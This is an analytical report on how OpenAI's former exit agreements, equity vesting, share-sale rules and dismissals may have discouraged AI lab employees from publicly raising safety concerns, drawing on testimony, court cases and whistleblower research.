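The May memo left open who could sell their equity. In June, OpenAI promised current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part in sales again, and said it would not force redemptions. Current staff would still get priority, but only if holders wanted to sell more than investors would buy. Former employees were eligible for the SoftBank purchase of December 2024 and again in August 2025, when sellers needed at least two years' service, according to Fortune (2025).

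### Why an unused threat can work

Nobody is known to have lost vested equity for refusing to sign or for criticising OpenAI. Besides the company's word, one piece of evidence is that no one has come forward to say they lost units for refusing to sign. Anyone who had would not have agreed to the secrecy clause, and would have had a grievance and journalists eager to hear it.

But if the threat works, and nearly everyone signs and stays quiet, the company has almost nobody to punish. OpenAI's clean record is therefore what one would expect whether it never meant to cancel any equity or the threat was frightening enough that it never had to.

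Even a small chance of punishment can be enough when the loss would be ruinous. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel his units. His expected loss would have been $200,000. But most people in his position would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, because losing $2 million would hurt the family more than ten times as much as losing $200,000. Economists often assume that losing half your wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the larger loss would hurt about 21 times as much, and the gamble is as bad as having, in millions of dollars,

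$$2.35^{0.9} \times 0.35^{0.1} \approx 1.94$$

for certain, which is a loss of about $400,000.

Secrecy made the risk harder to judge. Departing employees would have been much less afraid if they had known that earlier colleagues had refused to sign and kept their units. But people who signed could not discuss the terms, and those who refused might not have known for years whether they could sell their units.

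Some signers say the threat had no effect on them. One, who had since joined METR, wrote in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that losing equity had never crossed her mind and that fear of financial penalties had not affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought researchers did hold back, but mainly because of confidentiality agreements, because labs can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and because they wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

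Her account gives reason to doubt that one clause explains the silence. But she had sold all her OpenAI equity the previous year and was willing to discuss the agreement in public. Someone with $2 million still in the company may well have felt differently and been much less likely to write about it.

### Would the clause have held up?

A lawyer argued in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* that the non-disparagement promise was probably unenforceable. The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, but readers can now compare the argument with the leaked papers.

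It starts from the principle that each side of a contract must give something. A company can usually impose new terms on current staff because it continues to employ them in return. A departing employee gets no continued employment and already owns her vested units, so if OpenAI only lets her keep them, it gives her nothing for her promise. She also never knowingly agreed to silence when she was hired, because lawyers normally understand a "general release" as giving up the right to sue.

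The lawyer saw two ways OpenAI might still win. One was that the employment papers might define "general release" more broadly than usual. The Aestas agreement partly supports this, because it required the release to be acceptable to the company. But it describes a release of claims about events up to the day the person left, and a lifelong promise about future speech does not easily fit that description. The other argument, which may be stronger, is that the units had always come with the condition of signing a release. If so, the employee did not fully own them until she signed, and keeping them was a real benefit.

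The other possibility was that OpenAI had added something new, however small, in exchange for the promise. The published release offers only the vested units. A mutual agreement does give the employee something new, because the company also promises not to criticise her. The agreements that OpenAI kept in force were mutual, so they were probably among the easiest to defend.

Other reasons to doubt that the clause was enforceable include federal rules against gagging whistleblowers. Nobody has reported a ruling on it, and one might never have become public, because the release sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco. A departing employee who fought and lost would have had to pay OpenAI's legal fees. One signer later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, but such advice would have been much use only within the seven days.

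### Terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, after claims on the forum LessWrong that some of its staff had signed them in secret, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there for the company. He said Anthropic had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. It had begun removing them on 1 June, shortly after the news about OpenAI. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

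These terms put less pressure on a leaver than OpenAI's did, because someone who refused to sign gave up severance pay that she had not yet earned. They were also probably easier to enforce, since severance is a new payment in exchange for a promise. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. OpenAI's terms had the same fault.

Google DeepMind's best-known restriction on departing staff is the non-compete clause, which bars them from joining a competitor for a set time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had non-competes lasting six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and that the company might keep paying them during that time. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Companies generally cannot enforce these clauses in California, where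 OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

A non-compete can discourage criticism without forbidding it. A researcher who has lost confidence in DeepMind's safety work may have to spend a year away from the field before doing the same work at another lab, and she may be reluctant to criticise the company while it is still paying her. A former OpenAI employee who later worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, described a milder restriction in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. He was under a time-limited non-solicitation clause, which he called "way more normal" than OpenAI's terms.

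## Disclosures before and after the terms were withdrawn

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI began releasing former staff from their promise not to criticise it. They said more afterwards, in an open letter, a complaint to a regulator, testimony to the Senate and evidence in court, as we would expect if the promise had been keeping them quiet. But Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned the week before 23 May, and OpenAI had just launched GPT-4o after hurried safety tests. Former employees would therefore probably have spoken out more that summer even if their contracts had stayed the same.

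### What people had said before

Nobody seems to have compiled the public statements that former OpenAI staff made before May 2024, so this half of the comparison rests on a few well-known cases. The largest group of early leavers founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as more focused on safety. That implied some criticism of OpenAI, but they seem to have published no detailed account of what had gone wrong there. This is weak evidence that the clause worked, because a start-up has other reasons to avoid a public quarrel with a larger competitor. If Piper is right that these founders probably had mutual agreements, which OpenAI kept in force, the withdrawal did not free them to say more.

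The two best-known critics of that spring spoke before OpenAI withdrew the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign them. Leike posted his complaint about computing power within days of resigning, when he may not have signed anything yet. Kahn's sources backed up the complaint but stayed anonymous. If the clause worked, people who hadn't signed would speak openly and others would speak only in private, which is roughly what happened. But some of Kahn's sources may have been current employees, who had jobs to protect whatever the exit papers contained.

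### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo to former staff, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

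- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
- They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
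- They would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last principle was the most demanding. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and all six came from OpenAI. Four still worked there, so they had obvious reasons to hide their names. The other two had left, and OpenAI had just promised to release people like them from the non-disparagement clause. That clause is therefore a poor explanation for their caution, unless their agreements were mutual or they didn't trust the promise. They may have been more worried about confidentiality, future employers or the sale of their shares. Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind, but no current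 OpenAI employee did.

The Platformer newsletter article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The article also criticised the signatories for failing to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions.

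Platformer also offered a possible reply, that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. OpenAI had withdrawn its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality agreements. The withdrawal should therefore have led to more criticism, but not necessarily more facts. The letter fits this well, since it is full of worry but describes no incident at OpenAI.

Confidentiality doesn't excuse all of the vagueness, though. Leike complained about computing power without revealing anything technical, and OpenAI is not known to have taken action against him.

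### The securities complaint and the Senate hearing

The next disclosure was about contracts. A letter dated 1 July 2024 to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, referred to a formal complaint about OpenAI from "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage staff or investors from raising concerns with regulators. A press release from the law firm KKC, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), went further, claiming that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from taking safety concerns to federal regulators.

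That claim is hard to reconcile with the leaked exit release, which expressly let departing staff give information to government agencies. But the whistleblowers also complained about other agreements. Senator Grassley (2024), a longtime campaigner against restrictive contracts, wrote to Sam Altman that their letter raised concerns about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure terms. He asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had allowed it. If staff needed permission, the restriction would have affected people who had never seen an exit release.

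William Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team that became Superalignment, and had resigned that February. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) disclosed that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also confirmed Leike's account of the team's struggle for resources.

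Under questioning at the hearing, he said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date and only then worked out how much safety testing it could do (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

These are claims of fact from someone who saw the company from inside. The security claim is the most useful because OpenAI could have refuted it with its own access records. But Saunders gave no dates or technical details, so outsiders can't check it. He also told the senators that there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and that he doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. These forecasts are better informed because he spent three years at the company, but they aren't evidence of wrongdoing.

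Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified about what was apparently the incident Kokotajlo had described in June. She said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, which the two companies had set up to coordinate safety. If so, Microsoft was the one that skipped the check. Toner noted that the press had already reported the incident, and she told the senators that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. Her testimony was therefore valuable mainly as confirmation from someone who had been a director at the time.

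Toner was more cautious on a broader question. Senator Josh Hawley asked her whether Altman had been accurate when he told the Senate that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release. She said that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the question was "how much is enough" and who decided. She had no hidden fact to reveal on this point, since she and Altman could have agreed on every test OpenAI had run and still disagreed about whether the public was safe.

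### The court brief and the trial

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. OpenAI was planning to restructure as a for-profit company. The twelve argued that removing the nonprofit's control "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

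The brief was mostly an argument about a promise. According to The Decoder, the group also said that the nonprofit structure had been essential for attracting staff who cared about safety, and one member, Todor Markov, alleged that Altman had misled employees through deceptive statements and confidentiality agreements. The judge declined to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she then had to decide. Those assertions would have interested outsiders trying to understand OpenAI more than the legal argument would.

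All twelve gave their names, which All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* lists. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright had also signed the Right to Warn letter by name. Up to six of the other eight could have signed it anonymously, so the brief may have added as few as two new signatories. Some of the twelve were already well-known critics of OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, for example, had called on the company to become more accountable and transparent, according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025).

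Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, testified when the case reached trial in May 2026. She had worked on the AGI Readiness team and told the jury that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her time there. When the company dissolved her team, it offered members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw no opportunity to continue the work she cared about. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done". According to NeuronFeed, she also testified that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in Bing in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it.

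Campbell's testimony about her own team is strong evidence, because she gave it under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it. The coverage is less reliable on dates. Piedmont Exedra reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment, but the company had already done so in May 2024. Either she misremembered or the reporter conflated two events.

The jury also saw parts of a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Her testimony supports the former staff who distrusted Altman, but her complaint was about his leadership as a whole, not only safety.

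The most serious safety allegation that day came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that this was true, and the expert agreed that a board should not tolerate such conduct. The expert had no knowledge of the events, so his answer is not evidence that they happened.

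### How much the withdrawal explains

A clause that applied to departing employees could have silenced only some of these people.

| Date | Disclosure | Who made it | How many the old exit terms could have silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | 13 current and former employees | At most 6 |
| 1 July 2024 | Letter about the SEC complaint | One or more anonymous whistleblowers | Unknown |
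| 17 September 2024 | Senate hearing | 4 witnesses | At most 1 |
| 11 April 2025 | Court brief | 12 former employees | At most 10 |
| May 2026 | Trial testimony about safety | 1 former employee and 1 former director | Probably none |

Of the 13 who signed the letter, four still worked at OpenAI, two came from Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo had refused the terms, which leaves six. The four current employees may still have worried about what OpenAI would ask them to sign when they left. Besides Saunders, the witnesses at the Senate hearing were Toner, a former OpenAI director, and Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Google and Meta. Their complaints resembled Saunders's. Mitchell said that safety staff at technology companies are usually "left out of the room" when critical decisions come up. Campbell left OpenAI months after it had withdrawn the terms, so she presumably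 never had to sign them.

Across the letter and the brief, eleven named people could have been under the old terms, about 2% of the estimated 500 or more who might have signed them. This suggests that withdrawing the terms did not lead to widespread criticism. But most former employees had probably never wanted to criticise OpenAI. If only a dozen people had something important to say, a clause that silenced them could have kept the public from learning it, however many others had signed.

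Several other things changed at about the same time. Piper's articles had shown former employees that the press would take their stories seriously. After the departures that Kokotajlo counted, more people had something to tell, and the GPT-4o launch gave them a new reason to tell it. Grassley cites a Washington Post report in which employees said the company had "squeezed" the model's safety testing to meet its own deadline. The report linked the episode to several people's decision to speak out.

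Senators were drafting AI legislation and wanted witnesses. In September 2024, California's governor commissioned a study of AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that study, recommended whistleblower protections as a key way to make the industry more transparent. By then, a federal whistleblower bill for AI employees was also before Congress, as Sayidali and colleagues describe.

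The court disclosures depended even more on outside events. The twelve former employees wrote their brief because OpenAI was planning to restructure, and less than two weeks later a broader group including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter on the subject, Fortune reported. Campbell testified because Musk's lawyers called her, and they had reason to choose witnesses who would criticise OpenAI. TBS News' *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that the judge also warned both sides not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what former staff would say if asked about safety at length.

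The withdrawal probably helped at least a few people speak under their own names, especially those who still had a lot of money in OpenAI. The timing fits, and a lawyer would have advised them very differently in June than in April. But most of the increase could have happened anyway, and the withdrawal explains the new criticism better than it explains the new facts.

### Evidence that would isolate the clause

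The most direct evidence would be statements from people who signed, wanted to criticise OpenAI, and kept quiet because of the clause. Saunders came close to giving one when a senator asked him about whistleblowers. He described the exit terms and said they had "opened my eyes" to the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems, but he didn't say whether he had signed or had held anything back between February and May. The former employee now at METR, who did sign, wrote that fear of losing money had not affected her decisions.

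Statements like these would be more convincing with documents from the time, such as an unpublished draft from March 2024 or a message turning down a reporter because of the agreement. Years later, people can easily overestimate how much they wanted to say, and blaming a contract is more comfortable than admitting they were afraid for their careers.

Another approach is to compare OpenAI with a company whose exit terms did not change that month. Suppose that 1% of OpenAI's former safety staff publicly criticised the company in the year before May 2024, and 5% in the year after. Suppose also that the share at Google DeepMind rose from 1% to 3%. Press attention and politics might then account for two of the four percentage points by which OpenAI's figure rose. The other two would be the combined effect of the clause and of everything else peculiar to OpenAI, such as the end of Superalignment.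 (All of these figures are invented, and nobody appears to have collected the real ones.)

A comparison within OpenAI would deal with that last difficulty. Some former staff stayed bound by mutual agreements after May 2024, while others with similar jobs and leaving dates became free to speak. Both groups knew about Superalignment and received calls from the same reporters. If those who were released became much more critical and those still bound did not, the clause would be the most likely reason. But OpenAI seems to have made mutual agreements mainly with senior people, who may have had more to lose by speaking and more influence in private.

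## Studies of equity: how unvested and unsold shares affect speech

OpenAI has promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, but equity can make staff cautious even when nobody threatens to take it away. An employee who loses her job for speaking out stops vesting. Bad news about the company, or criticism that investors take seriously, lowers the value of any shares she hasn't sold. While the company is private, she also depends on it to arrange a sale and let her take part.

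### What it costs to leave early

Suppose a researcher has a $4 million equity grant that vests monthly over four years, with a six-month cliff. She earns $83,333 for each month of work but receives nothing until month six, when $500,000 vests at once. If she resigns at month four, she forfeits that $500,000. Staying the two extra months is therefore worth $250,000 a month in equity, three times the monthly rate after the cliff.

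The length of the cliff makes a big difference to someone who wants to leave at month four:

| Cliff | Vested at month four | Vested at month six | Gain from waiting two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $333,333 | $500,000 | $166,667 |
| Six months | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Twelve months | $0 | $0 | $0 (the first $1 million vests at month twelve) |

Until April 2025, new employees at OpenAI had to wait the usual twelve months before any of their equity vested. The company then cut the wait to six months, and that December it told staff it was abolishing the wait altogether, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. xAI had made a similar change in the summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, said the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any equity, Bloomberg Law's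 *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported. She was presumably thinking of ambitious projects, but the change also reduces the financial risk of raising a safety concern in the first months of the job.

According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026. He told Mills that he resigned after four months. His first shares would have vested two months later, in early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills does not give the size of his Anthropic grant, so the $500,000 above is only an illustration.

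The phrase "gave up his equity" in the headline of Mills's article makes Coxon's case sound more like Daniel Kokotajlo's than it was. Kokotajlo risked losing units he had already earned, while Coxon left without units he would have earned by working two more months. Many people leave jobs before their equity vests, and a new employer can compensate them with a new grant.

That compensation becomes harder to find when the share price has risen. Investors were discussing a valuation of $350 billion for Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The company listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. Suppose our researcher received her $4 million grant in February. Nine months later, the unvested part would have been worth $3.25 million at the February price but nearly $14 million at the listing price, or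 somewhat less after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued. A competitor might well match the first figure, but it would have to want her very badly to match the second.

### Who can sell, and when

OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and the company sets the terms, including the minimum length of service. One sale, which was pending during the staff revolt of November 2023, valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Palazzolo and Victor reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees* that the company widened it to include former employees. That was good news for people who had left, but it also reminded them that the company decided who could sell.

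Anthropic held similar share sales before it went public. In February 2026 it let outside investors buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least a year, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. A listing normally comes with a lock-up, an agreement by insiders not to sell for a fixed period. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the rules for employees:

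- They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.
- They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027.
- After that, most of them must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires many employees to wait 60.

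MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes from the prospectus that former employees were also among those who could sell on the first day. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a schedule in which the remaining restrictions end in stages, the last no later than about a year after the listing. After that, a former employee who criticises Anthropic should be able to sell to anyone on the exchange, and the company will no longer be able to exclude her from a sale. This is probably the largest improvement in former employees' freedom since OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, though Anthropic presumably didn't list its shares for that reason.

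The trading plans may have the opposite effect on current staff. Companies usually reserve them for senior executives. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, said the plans let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, so employees may learn more about what the company is doing. But an employee who has scheduled a sale for 60 days' time has a reason to stay quiet until it goes through, and she can't bring it forward if she decides to publish a warning.

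Anthropic's seven co-founders have a longer lock-up, but *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that they had filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares, about $280 million each. They probably sold at the offer price, before the shares fell, although the headline suggests they sold during the fall. Mint reports that existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering itself, which at $83 each would fetch the same $1.96 billion. The founders now have a great deal of cash whatever happens to the shares, while most employees have to wait to sell the bulk of theirs.

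### The effect of criticism on the share price

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity at the listing, according to reports cited in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but a typical employee owns less, because most joined recently and the earliest employees hold far more.

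Suppose a researcher with $2 million in shares publishes a warning and the price falls by 1%. She loses $20,000, which would hardly stop someone who believed that lives were at stake. But her colleagues together lose about $2.3 billion, and most of them can't sell before the price drops. So the pressure to keep quiet may come more from them than from her own holdings.

One person's warning may not affect the share price. Ten weeks after Coxon's widely read posts, investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Tangermann writes that the company had reportedly hoped for up to $2 trillion, but he blames the shortfall on public hostility to AI and data centres around the midterm elections. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the next day, a fall of 21%. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributed the fall to fears of insider selling and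 a weak market. When prices move that much, an employee would struggle to tell whether her criticism had cost anyone money.

#### Shares pledged to charity

Many Anthropic employees have pledged to donate some of their shares. The company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. It had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

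An employee who gives away half her shares has less of her own money at stake, which might make her more willing to speak. But the match gives her another reason to care about the share price. If she pledges $1 million in shares at three to one, her charity expects $4 million, and a 10% fall costs it $400,000. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. So the employees most worried about AI may also be the ones whose favourite causes depend on Anthropic's share price.

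Pledging to charity also gives employees a little power inside the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, creates a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These Class E shares carry votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees get them almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees therefore have some influence that doesn't depend on speaking publicly, but they can use it against the Trust only if the founders agree.

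### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

The best direct evidence on equity and silence comes from accounting research. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options granted to employees other than top executives at American public companies that had broken financial reporting rules. It tests whether companies granted more options while they were misreporting, and whether the misreporting companies that granted more options faced fewer whistleblower allegations.

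The answer to both was yes. This is what we would expect if managers used options to buy silence, or if options kept people quiet without anyone planning it. But options were not assigned at random, and other explanations also fit. A company that inflates its profits usually has an inflated share price, which makes options an attractive way to pay people. Staff who are excited about a rising share price may also be slower to suspect fraud, so some of them may have had nothing to report.

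Bad news also tends to reduce the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of ordinary shares. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an employee can use an option now to buy it at $80. If the price falls to $90, a shareholder loses 10%, but the profit from using the option halves, from $20 to $10. If the price falls below $80, there is no profit in using the option. The effect of options in this study may therefore be stronger than the effect of the shares or share-like units that many AI researchers hold.

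### Whether rewards bring people forward

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

In the same study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare frauds often cheat the government, and an American employee who sues on the government's behalf can receive a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

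*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had a moral motive, while eight (27%) had a financial one. Money could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

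Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money doesn't show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for coming forward.

Their figures on what held people back are more relevant to equity. They found signs of social pressure in 14 cases, fear of retaliation in 13, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 12. Concern about harming the organisation appeared in only two. This fits the idea that people worry more about colleagues' disapproval than about the company's fortunes.

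However, the sample can't show how often shares keep people quiet, because everyone in it spoke. Beri and Baker tried to make up for this by recording what they could about colleagues who said nothing, but they found too little to publish. Also, 13 of the 30 cases were in government, where employees have no shares to lose.

### How far fraud cases apply to AI risk

Fraud is illegal, and accounts or emails can prove it, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. OpenAI broke no known law by refusing Superalignment's requests for computing power, and Coxon's main complaint was about a race that many companies are running openly. An official who receives such a warning may fully agree with it but find no offense to punish.

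That weakens the case for rewards in particular, because whistleblowers usually receive a percentage of a fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30%. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million, so a researcher on those terms would get at most $300,000, less than our invented employee gains by waiting two months for her cliff. The researcher would also be unlikely to receive it, since the commission got about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker recommend a higher percentage for AI, partly because whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers, but with fines this low the reward would still be small.

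A safety warning is also less certain than a fraud disclosure to lower the share price. Exposing fraud shows investors that past profits were false, so the price almost has to fall. A warning that a model is dangerously capable might lower the price by frightening investors or bringing regulation closer, but it might also raise it by convincing investors that the product is powerful. An AI researcher may therefore have less reason than an accountant who exposes fraud to expect that speaking up will wipe out her savings.

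The findings about retaliation and social pressure probably apply better to AI companies. AI research is a small field in which people change employers often and know each other well, so a critic may lose friends and future colleagues at several companies. People can fear this even when the company hasn't broken a law. Some of the 30 cases also resemble AI risk more than fraud does. Six involved safety violations, and the sample includes David Lochridge, who raised safety concerns about OceanGate's submersible about five years before it imploded.

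Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes as one way for governments to check whether AI developers follow agreed rules. They find these programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Equity could plausibly increase that loyalty, since everyone who knows about the violation also owns part of the company that exposure would hurt.

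### When money makes people freer

Wealth can also free employees to speak, because those who have sold nothing and have rent to pay are much easier to frighten. An employee with the average Anthropic holding could have sold about $4.4 million of shares on the first day, before tax. She would still have had 90% of her stake to worry about, but she could have left the industry and never needed a reference from Anthropic.

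A few cases fit this view. The former OpenAI employee who openly discussed her exit agreement had already sold all her equity, and the Google researchers who resigned over safety had presumably vested theirs. Coxon had his OpenAI equity, although Mills doesn't report whether he had been able to sell any.

Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton publicly supported Coxon about ten weeks before the listing, when they presumably held Anthropic shares that they couldn't yet sell on an exchange. But they didn't accuse the company of hiding anything, and senior researchers are hard to replace, so a junior colleague with a specific complaint may not be as free to speak.

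Researchers can use the selling dates to test these ideas. When employees can sell another 35% of their shares early in 2027, more of them will probably resign, as people often do once they have been paid. If those with the most to sell also become much more critical than colleagues with little to sell, that would suggest unsold shares had discouraged them from speaking. If they leave and say nothing, the shares probably did more to keep them in their jobs than to keep them quiet.

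Giving up equity can also make a warning more believable. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the shares and then resigned, perhaps to a larger audience in the week of the listing. Coxon's early resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said. It is harder to judge how much he sacrificed, because $500,000 means less to a person who already has valuable shares elsewhere. Those shares were in one of the two companies he accused, and the slowdown he wanted would probably reduce their value.

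His sacrifice supports his sincerity much more than his accuracy, since a person can give up a fortune over a mistaken forecast.

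## Case reports: dismissals that the company and the researchers explain differently

Employees who resign can choose when to leave, as Jacob Coxon did, but when a company fires someone, it chooses the day and often gives the first public account of why. Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had recently opposed it over safety or security. It accused all five of misconduct. All five reject its account, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

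### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from safety to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Neither report could identify what the two had allegedly leaked.

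Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recounted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against theft by foreign governments, and had sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. Executives were unhappy, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him months later, it told him he would have received only another warning if he had not sent the memo.

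The alleged leak was a different document. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner had sent three outside researchers what he called a benign brainstorming document. He said that he had removed the sensitive details first and that colleagues often shared safety ideas this way. He also said that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If that line was the main secret, it revealed little, because the company had publicly given Superalignment four years from July 2023 to finish its work.

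An OpenAI spokeswoman said in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. So the two sides agree that he raised concerns but disagree about whether OpenAI dismissed him for it. The written warning, if it exists, would be the most useful document, because it would show that OpenAI had disciplined an employee for taking a security problem to its board. That would make his account of the dismissal much easier to believe.

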